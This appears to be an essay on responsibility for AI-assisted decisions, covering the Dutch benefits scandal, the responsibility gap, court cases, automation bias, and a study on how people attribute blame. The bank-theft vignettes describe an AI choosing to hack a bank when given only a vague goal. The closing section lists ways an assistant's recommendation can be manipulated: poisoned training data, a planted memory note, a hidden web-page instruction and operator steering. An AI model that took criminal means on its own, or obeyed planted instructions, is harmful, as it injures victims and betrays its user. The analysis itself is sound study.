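*Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), Amnesty's FAQ about its own report, calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. This seems right. If the authorities had picked applications at random, people without Dutch nationality would not have faced extra checks because of the model, but parents would still have lost a year's benefit over minor errors. If the authorities had reclaimed only the amounts in doubt, the unfair checks would have continued but led to much smaller debts. Many families were ruined only because they faced both the unfair checks and the loss of a full year's benefit.

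Agencies in other countries still use similar models. The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* names Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia, and reports that algorithms in Denmark and France rated people as higher risk because of their nationality or low income. NL Times (2026) reported in May that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

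By List's argument, the Dutch tax authority is a better candidate for a group agent than the panel in the benefits office, because it pursued the same policy for years. But parliament had passed the law, and a court had upheld the harshest reading of it. If only the tax authority counts as the agent, part of what ruined the families came from outside it. If the agent also includes parliament and the court, it is hard to name a goal that all three shared.

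## How responsibility and credit are assigned

The families in the Dutch scandal could blame officials, politicians and judges, who had all made choices. But some philosophers think that when a machine keeps learning after its makers sell it, it may not be fair to blame anyone for what it does.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with simpler devices, such as candles. Someone who burns her house down while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. People have control over a candle because they know roughly what it will do, but nobody expects it to explode.

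A lift that learns is harder to place. Some tall buildings have lifts that adapt to the traffic in the building so as to shorten the average wait. Suppose one of them leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting that costs her company a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it went into service. Better programming would not remove every such error either, since the lift learns by trial and error. The argument runs roughly as follows:

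1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it.
2. She had enough control only if she could have predicted the machine's behaviour and prevented it.
3. Nobody can predict everything that a machine will do if it keeps learning while in use.
4. So such a machine will do some things for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias adds that people will not give up these machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the responsibility gap as a matter of degree, since the less people can control a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

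Harms that are nobody's fault are not new. In another of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars. His radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost through taxes or insurance. One could treat the lift's error the same way. The responsibility gap is troubling only if someone ought to answer for such errors, and the obvious candidates are the people who chose to use a machine whose behavior they could not predict.

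### Replies to Matthias

Blaming the people who deployed the machine means rejecting the second premise. A man who lets an aggressive dog run loose in a park cannot predict whom it will bite, but he is responsible when it bites someone because he could foresee that kind of harm and could have used a lead. Matthias accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate question and adds that there may have been no safer lift to sell. He also thinks statistics don't help, since knowing that 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly does not rule out an error. This seems too strict, because people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing how it will turn out.

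The reply works less well when the risk was worth taking. Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its developers made it err towards false alarms, because missing a cancer would be worse. If a clinic explains this to its patients and has no better option, it seems wrong to blame the clinic or the developers when a healthy woman spends a month believing she has cancer. It would be equally wrong to blame a careful doctor who made the same mistake. So there are still harms for which nobody is to blame, with or without machines that learn.

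Another reply is that several people can share responsibility without each having less of it. If two burglars carry off a safe that neither could lift alone, each is guilty of the whole theft. Pivotality gives a similar result for causal responsibility, since two officials whose approvals are both necessary score 1 each. Compensation, however, has to be divided. A claimant who has lost £900 should get back only £900 in total, so someone has to decide how much each party pays. And if the developers, the managers and the caseworker have all acted reasonably, there is no blame for them to share.

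The last reply is to decide in advance who will answer for the system. Elish (2019) notes in *Moral Crumple Zones* that American aviation rules do this by making the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft. A rule like this can settle who must explain an accident, pay for it and prevent the next one. Someone who accepts the role knows what she is taking on, but accepting it doesn't give her any more control. Matthias considers having a human expert confirm every cancer diagnosis a program makes and take responsibility for it, but points out that the program exists for places that have no such expert.

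### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's version, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted in March 1979. A relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily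 on Human Error". The managers received less attention, although they had chosen to keep the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a pipe involved in the accident.

In 2009, an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus had begun to replace sensors of this type, but not yet on this aircraft.

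American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. Regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, the failure is attributed to the pilot.

The pilots made a serious mistake, and for a while they had enough altitude to correct it, so some of the blame may have been fair. Elish does not deny that operators contributed to these accidents. However, showing that they received too much blame requires an independent estimate of how much control they had, which newspaper headlines cannot provide.

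Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the mid-1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses while telling the technician that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could not have known about the error, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that operators are most at risk of blame just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it. The Therac-25 accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. But the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that so many programmers and executives had worked on the machine that it was hard to see which of them were responsible. She calls this the problem of many hands.

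The caseworker in the benefits office could easily become a moral crumple zone. She made the final decision on the stopped payment, and her managers can truthfully say that she was free to let it continue. The office makes this more likely if it names her in advance as the person responsible for each file. It would be fairer for the managers to answer for the threshold and the four minutes, since they can change both.

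### Ratings of a bank theft

People do not always blame the nearest human. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked participants in Britain and the United States to read a story in which a user and an AI system cause a theft from a bank. In one version, the user tells the AI to make money quickly by breaking into accounts at the bank. In another, the user only asks it to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides to hack the bank.

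Carro and Lagnado recruited about 160 people for each of the three studies in the table. The table separates the studies by who gives the instruction and whether the story mentions a developer. Each participant read one version of the story and rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the losses. The ratings did not have to add up to 100.

| Version of the story | Human | AI | Developer |
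|---|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | – |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | – |
| AI tells human to hack the bank | 84 | 56 | – |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 93 | 27 | – |
| Human tells AI to hack the bank, developer had ignored test results | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking, developer had skipped tests | 38 | 73 | 82 |

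Ratings depended heavily on who chose the means. When Henry ordered the hacking, participants rated him above the AI, even though the AI carried it out. When the AI chose the hacking, they rated it well above him. The ratings barely changed further when the AI also chose the goal (48 for Henry and 78 for the AI). Blame ratings followed the same pattern. This gives a user who wants to cheat another reason to set a vague goal, as some people could in the die-roll experiment.

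When the instruction named the crime, participants rated the human higher than the AI, whether he gave the order or obeyed it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human who obeys as free to refuse, and an AI as acting under someone else's control. Participants also rated a human who chose to rob the bank higher than an AI that made the same choice, 93 versus 80.

Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests lowered Henry's responsibility rating from 51 to 38, even though the new version also mentioned that he had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised. The AI's rating did not change significantly. The total of all the ratings rose from about 130 to 193, so participants were not dividing up a fixed amount. Philosophers may be right that one person's responsibility need not shrink when others share it, but these participants sometimes judged as if it did.

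Henry's rating fell further, to 25, in a study that added no new person but described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Henry had done the same thing as before. If the difference is real, a company could reduce the blame on a user, or on its own staff, just by describing its software in more detail. But the evidence for both drops is weaker than the evidence for differences within a study, because Carro and Lagnado recruited participants for each study separately, and those in the later studies were about eight years older on average.

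The results only partly support Timaite and Castelle's worry that people will blame an AI product instead of its maker. Participants held the user less responsible when the AI chose its own means, but they rated the developer as highly responsible no matter who had chosen the hacking.

Carro and Lagnado think their findings count against the responsibility gap, since participants continued to hold people responsible. However, Matthias claims that doing so would sometimes be unjust, and a survey cannot show whether it is. For example, newspapers in 1979 held the operators at Three Mile Island responsible, but that did not establish whether the operators deserved the blame.

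### A contract between two programs

Courts have to decide who bears a loss even if nobody seems to deserve it. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned contracts that two programs had made without anyone watching. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that placed most of the offers on the exchange. As the offers ran out, the exchange's software calculated that two customers might be unable to repay their loans and automatically bought the cryptocurrency Ether for them at the best price available.

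A trading program run by a company called B2C2 offered to sell Ether for about 10 bitcoins each, when the market price was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for Ether worth about 12 bitcoins. Quoine, which ran the exchange, cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because of a mistake. Under Singapore law, a basic mistake by one side can undo a contract if the other side knew of it, or in some cases should have known. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. Four of the five judges held that when programs always give the same output for the same input, a court should look at what the programmer knew, from the time he wrote the program until it made the contract. They asked whether B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept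 his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of this.

Boonen had set the price of 10 bitcoins so that his program would have a number to use if the exchange ran out of offers, and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. The majority accepted that he had not planned to exploit anyone's mistake, so the contracts stood. They also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the contracts.

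The majority answered that a programmer need only have foreseen the type of mistake that occurred, after critics objected that he could not foresee a particular mistake years ahead. A similar answer applies to Matthias's argument, which requires people to predict more than the law usually expects of them.

Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. B2C2 itself reacted the next morning with an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades despite its carelessness, because doing so would not have harmed anyone who had relied on them. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not agree to be bound by whatever they do.

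The majority's rule gives traders certainty, because they know that deals made by their programs will bind them. It is less useful for software that learns. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for computers that could be said to have minds of their own. If an AI agent had set the price of 10 bitcoins itself, its developers might never have considered the price of Ether. The majority's reasoning would then allow a court to ask what the company running the agent knew. Mance's test would be easier to apply, because it concerns how people would react to the result, not how the software produced it. But it is a test for undoing a bargain, so it would not help a court decide who should pay for irreversible harm.

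### A company's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for wrong advice from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt had used the chatbot on the airline's website when he booked a flight after his grandmother's death, and it misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal found the airline owed the chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

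Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal, as quoted by the law firm Lerners, said this amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity" and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal's approach is much like assigning roles in advance, in that a company that puts a chatbot on its website must take care over what it tells customers. Under this approach, it does not matter whether the chatbot has intentions or whether anyone at the airline knew about the wrong advice.

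The case is a modest precedent. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it an incremental development because earlier decisions had dealt with people's liability for automated tools they had programmed in advance. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, describes it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The decision also leaves part of Matthias's problem unsolved, because the tribunal found the airline negligent. A passenger misled by a chatbot that the company had tested thoroughly might have no claim. A law that made companies pay for such errors whether or not they had been careless would compensate the passenger without requiring anyone to deserve blame.

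Developers may also have to answer to regulators. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine companies that break the Act's rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind most chatbots and agents.

### Who is the author of a proof?

People try to avoid blame but compete for credit, and a proof found with the help of AI raises the question of who should get the credit. A paper could list only humans as authors, however much of the work the AI model did. It could instead name the model or the company that built it.

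Readers normally learn from an author's name who did the work and who will answer for mistakes. If the model is the author, readers know where the proof came from, but the model cannot be penalized if the proof is wrong. A company can answer for mistakes, as Air Canada had to, but readers cannot tell from its name how much its staff contributed. If only humans can be authors, someone always vouches for the paper, but a mathematician who typed in a problem and checked the result might get credit for a proof she could not have found herself.

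Answering for mistakes is less of a burden in mathematics than in most fields, because software can check some proofs line by line. Someone still has to make sure that the statement the software checked is the theorem stated in the paper. This is a reason to name a responsible human on every paper, but not to credit her with the proof.

In Carro and Lagnado's study, participants gave a causal rating of 51 to a human who had set only the goal and 80 to the AI that chose the means. If people judged credit in the same way, they would give some to a mathematician who chose the problem, but more to the system that found the proof. However, the study was about a crime, and people may be more willing to blame a machine than to praise it. Mathematicians could avoid choosing between the two by stating separately in their papers who chose the problem, who or what found the proof, and who will correct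 it if it is wrong. This would describe the work more accurately than any single name, but it would not settle whose name the theorem should have.

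## Why failures in the algorithmic component go unnoticed

Nobody can be held accountable for an error until someone notices it. Errors are hard to notice in the benefits office because a wrong score looks just like a right one. The office depends on its staff to find the model's errors, and it may also judge the model by how many they find.

### A falling override rate

The override rate is the share of a system's outputs that its human users reject or change. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to decide 10,000 files a year, and the model gets 500 of them wrong. In the first year, staff check every file and catch 60 per cent of the errors. By the second year they trust the model, so they check a random fifth of the files, read them faster, and catch 40 per cent of the errors in that sample.

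| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 500 | 500 |
| Files checked | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors in the checked files | 500 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 300 | 40 |
| Errors missed | 200 | 460 |
| Override rate | 3% | 0.4% |

The model was right 95 per cent of the time in both years. If staff never overrule a correct decision, the share of wrong final decisions rose from 2 to 4.6 per cent as overrides fell from 3 to 0.4 per cent of all files. A manager who treats overrides as the model's errors will think that its accuracy rose from 97 to 99.6 per cent. Calculating the override rate from only the files that staff checked would not reveal the problem, since 40 overrides in 2,000 files is 2 per cent, which is still lower than the first year's 3 per cent.

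Let e be the model's error rate, c the share of files that staff check, and d the share of errors they catch in those files. Then:

Override rate = e × c × d

Wrong final decisions = e × (1 − c × d)

A lower override rate is good if e has fallen and bad if c or d has. If the model had improved to only 67 errors and staff had checked as carefully as in the first year, they would also have overruled it about 40 times but missed only 27 errors instead of 460. Ru (2026) makes the general point in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* that similar overall figures can hide very different divisions of work and control between people and AI.

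The office can estimate c × d by planting errors. Suppose it adds 50 files with known mistakes and staff catch four of them, or 8 per cent. Dividing the 40 real overrides by 0.08 gives 500, the true number of errors. The estimate is rough, because catching six would have given 333 and two would have given 1,000. The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones, and someone has to remove them before a claimant gets a letter.

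*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not easily tell how often the model was wrong overall. Sánchez suggests that the rate at which doctors override a model could be a safety indicator, but says that this needs testing first. Override rates would be more informative alongside a count of errors deliberately planted in the model's output.

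### Checking less when the system is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends despite evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem the system did not flag.

Checking less can be sensible. A careful caseworker finds errors every day if a model is wrong on one file in 20, but if it is wrong on one in 1,000, she may read for weeks without finding any, and her time may be better spent elsewhere. Once she stops reading, though, she cannot notice if the error rate rises again.

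In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot show how much those contributed to their trust. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. In another experiment, doctors did about equally badly whether they thought the same wrong advice came from an AI system or a human expert, so the effect may arise partly because people are generally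 ready to take advice.

Omissions are harder to notice because there is no advice to question. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent alone and 39 per cent with the AI. The study was small and included an unusually high number of AI errors.

Automation bias varies with the people and the task. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0 per cent of a sample of the public showed it, compared with 3.9 per cent of cadets at the West Point military academy. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation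 bias and four that did not. All four had tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine had recruited online workers with no stake in the result. This is a good reason to doubt that the largest effects carry over to offices and hospitals, although a caseworker with four minutes per file also has little incentive to check carefully.

One remedy is to have people decide before they see the system's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. Deciding first also makes automation bias measurable. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes counting the cases in which someone changes a right answer to the system's wrong one. In the original benefits office, the caseworker reads only flagged files, so she knows the model's verdict before she opens them. The managers would have to mix in unflagged files without telling her which were which. That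 would take more of her time, but she could also find overpayments the model had missed.

### Skills that people stop using

Even a caseworker who wants to check the model's output may become worse at checking it if the model has done most of the work for a year. Her loss of skill can go unnoticed while the model performs well. It matters most when a correct result depends on combining her knowledge with the model's output.

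The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It compared 795 examinations from the three months before the centres introduced such software with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

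The study was observational, so something other than the software may explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. The estimate is also imprecise, ranging from a fall of 1.6 percentage points to one of 10.5. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

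It is also unclear whether the doctors had lost a skill. They averaged 28 years of experience, and three months seems a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark something. A Norwegian trial fits this explanation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

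| Doctors | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it with other patients. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to rely on the software, since it had not helped them find more polyps. For beginners, the software may even be good training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with it later performed better.

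A decline in people's unaided performance can make the software look better than it is. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28 per cent of patients before they get the software. Afterwards, they find them in 30 per cent of patients when they use it and 22 per cent when they don't. A hospital that compares only the later figures will credit the software with a gain of eight percentage points, although six of those points come from the decline in unaided detection. Zhou reports that Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for earlier trials, but Zhou considers it hard to support without knowing which doctors in those trials had already used AI.

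The Polish centres switched the software off on some days, which let the researchers measure the decline. Nearly half of the later examinations in the study took place without the software. If the software caused the decline, this much regular practice without it was not enough to prevent it. Doctors may also need to learn what they missed, for example from recorded examinations in which an expert has marked every adenoma.

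### Many users of one system

People who make different mistakes can often catch each other's. A claimant wrongly refused by one office may succeed at another. But if both offices use the same model, both refuse her, and their agreement makes the refusal look right. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises an argument by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that a shared scoring system can be the best choice for each organisation separately and still leave society worse off, because the errors coincide.

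The loss can be calculated for forecasts. Suppose someone averages n forecasts whose errors all have variance σ², a measure of how widely they spread, and correlation ρ with one another. The variance of the average's error is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If three forecasts are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance of their average falls to a third of σ². If ρ is 0.77, the variance falls only to 0.85σ², about the same as with 1.2 independent forecasts. Adding more forecasts cannot reduce the variance below ρσ². *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) calls a similar quantity the "risk floor" and argues that more capable models can raise it. For example, if every model improves and σ² falls from 1 to 0.8, but ρ rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the floor rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

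*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) is the source of the 0.77 correlation. Spiro had three language models from different companies answer 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. His conclusion that they act as a single oracle with some noise overstates how alike they are, because he measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Two people who know nothing and answer "50 per cent" to every question have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. The correlation does show that averaging the three models helps little. Spiro found no sign that human forecasters had taken on the models' errors, but his test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated.

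Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one set of tests they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if each chose at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Some of the agreement may arise because one wrong option is more plausible than the others, which the 33 per cent baseline ignores. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" always depends on assumptions about how often independent models would agree.

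Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If every firm ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants may have been weaker, so the gap does not measure unfairness. But an applicant whom the models misjudge has fewer places left to try, and if no firm interviews her, none learns how she would have done in the job.

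### What chatbot outages reveal

A sudden outage lets researchers study how much people depend on a shared system. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied ChatGPT outages during American stock market hours. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, reports that there were eight such outages and that trading volume fell by roughly 10 per cent of its average level. The fall began only about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to interpret information rather than to place orders.

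Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, compared 21 outages with the same times of day on the five previous trading days. During the outages, trading by private investors fell by 5.6 per cent and indicators of disagreement among investors rose. Share prices also moved together less, with one common factor explaining 11.4 per cent of the movement across the market, compared with 17.0 per cent at normal times. Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike.

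Investors might also agree because ChatGPT helps them understand the same news correctly. But He finds that some price movements associated with private investors' selling reversed within days when ChatGPT was available, which is consistent with overreaction. Several of these results are only weakly significant, and He could not see what anyone had asked the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues found that AI-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* offers a model that can account for both findings, in which markets benefit at first as more investors use AI, until their shared errors outweigh the better information.

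These outages are better evidence of dependence than of harm from wrong answers. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that a temporary national ban on ChatGPT reduced the productivity of novice software developers by 15.2 per cent, with no significant change for more experienced ones. The novices knew at once that the chatbot was gone and could look for another way to work. They would have had less reason to do so if it had stayed available but become less accurate.

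Asking people to make the first judgment independently helps with shared errors only if they actually do so. Two caseworkers who consult the same chatbot before comparing notes provide little more than one opinion. Switching one of them to another company's model may not help much, because good models often make the same mistakes. Testing against old files with known correct answers would be a better check, because it doesn't depend on agreement.

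### The flash crash of 2010

Systems can also cause harm together when each works as designed. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9 per cent, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. American regulators later traced the crash partly to an investment company that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program kept its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price.

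Other firms' high-speed programs bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. This reselling raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster, although few traders wanted to buy. The contracts' price stopped falling after an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds.

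Everybody noticed the crash, but the weakness behind it was hard to see beforehand. Tested on its own, the selling program would have followed its 9 per cent rule correctly. But it used trading volume as a sign of how many people wanted to buy, which works only while other programs are not passing the same contracts back and forth. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of AI development, arguing that it concentrates on what single models can do and neglects what happens when they interact. Planted errors would not have helped, because there was no wrong output for a person to catch. The pause in trading worked because it interrupted the interaction, which nobody had to understand first. Regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation, and prosecutors later argued that a trader's deliberately deceptive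 orders had also contributed.

### Outputs that become evidence

A system's outputs can also affect the data that people use to judge it. Suppose that 60 of the 1,000 files in the original benefits office contain an overpayment, and that the model flags 40 of them. The caseworker reads only flagged files, so at best she finds those 40. The office's records then show that the model flagged every known overpayment. If the developers retrain the model on these records, it will learn to treat files like the other 20 as safe, and the office will have even less reason to look at them. Checking a random sample of unflagged files would give the office data that does not depend on the model's flags.

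The loop can also involve people's judgment. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people viewed each group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether it looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. An AI system trained on their answers then classified 65 per cent of new groups as sad. Other people answered "sad" 50 per cent of the time before working with this system, 56 per cent on average while working with it, and 61 per cent by the end.

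The system amplified the bias because the human answers were so inconsistent. If the training answers are random except that 53 per cent of them are "sad", a system trained to predict them does best by always answering "sad". Glickman and Sharot's system did this when they trained it on such answers. When they used accurate answers with the same small bias, the bias did not grow. The effect should therefore be strongest where people's judgments are unreliable, which is also where an organisation is most likely to want help from software. However, the task was deliberately difficult, and Glickman and Sharot also found that working with an accurate system improved people's judgments.

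The experiment also shows a limit to having people decide before they see the system's answer. Participants judged each group of faces first, and these first answers still became biased. A caseworker who records her verdict before seeing the score is protected from that score, but not from the effect of hundreds of earlier scores on what she finds suspicious. The office would also need judgments from people who had not worked with the model, or files whose correct answers it had established another way.

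### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office scandal is a clear example of an organisation using a system's errors as evidence against people, although the system was ordinary accounting software, not AI. In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who ran most of the branches as independent businesses, counted their cash and compared it with the amount Horizon calculated they should have. Faults in the software sometimes made money appear to be missing. The Post Office demanded that the sub-postmasters make up these shortfalls, and many did so from their savings.

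Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on the Horizon accounting software. In 2019, the High Court in London found that the software had contained errors that could cause shortfalls in branch accounts, and in 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds of the convictions.

Each response to a shortfall made the fault harder to find. When a sub-postmaster paid, the discrepancy disappeared from the accounts. When one pleaded guilty, often to avoid a more serious charge, the Post Office could cite the conviction as further evidence that Horizon was reliable. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and sub-postmasters usually had no access to the technical records that might have provided it. Many also said that the Post Office's helpline staff had told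 them nobody else was having such problems.

The number of cases could have been a warning, since so many people with clean records were unlikely to have started stealing after new software arrived. But the Post Office could also take the number as proof that Horizon was catching thieves whom the old paper accounts had missed. Like the falling override rate, the number was consistent with both a working system and a faulty one. To tell which it had, the Post Office needed evidence that did not come from Horizon's totals. It could have entered transactions with known results in test branches, or investigated the software as well as the person at the counter whenever a shortfall appeared.

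## How manipulation of one component changes the joint action

Someone who tampers with a system can choose its errors, whereas nobody chose which Post Office branches the faults in Horizon would affect. The tamperer can therefore keep the errors rare, make each one look reasonable, and put them where nobody is likely to check.

Suppose a benefits office's model makes 500 ordinary mistakes in 10,000 files. Staff who check 200 files at random will come across about ten of them. An employee then takes bribes from ten ineligible people and alters the model so that it approves their files, which lowers its accuracy only from 95 to 94.9 per cent. A random check of 200 files has about an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of including at least one of these ten, and whoever finds one will probably take it for an ordinary mistake. Planting test errors wouldn't help much, because the office can plant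 only the kinds of error it has thought of.

Tampering also adds a party to the joint action. The dishonest employee now helps to decide these ten cases, although the caseworkers see the same screens as before. Swarup (2025), in *Agency in the Age of AI*, lists ways an adversary could reduce someone's agency, such as interfering with her plans, beliefs or choice of goals. A person who does some of her thinking with a tool can be attacked through it.

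### Four ways to change one recommendation

The owner of a bakery asks her AI assistant which payroll service to use. It recommends a firm that is cheap and good at handling irregular shifts. She checks both claims, finds that they are true, and signs a contract. The answer left out a rival that is better and cheaper. Someone could have caused this omission at any of four points:

1. Training data. Someone working for the firm put praise for it on many web pages, and developers trained the model on them.
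2. Stored memory. Weeks ago, the assistant saved a note that this firm is the one to trust, and the owner never noticed.
3. Material the system reads. The assistant consulted a web page containing a hidden instruction to leave out the firm's rivals.
4. The target set by the operator. The company that runs the assistant earns a commission from the firm and has instructed the assistant to favour it.

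The owner sees the same recommendation in all four cases. If someone asks why she chose the firm, she can cite the price and the shifts, so by Anscombe's test she chose it intentionally. She will also consider the decision her own.

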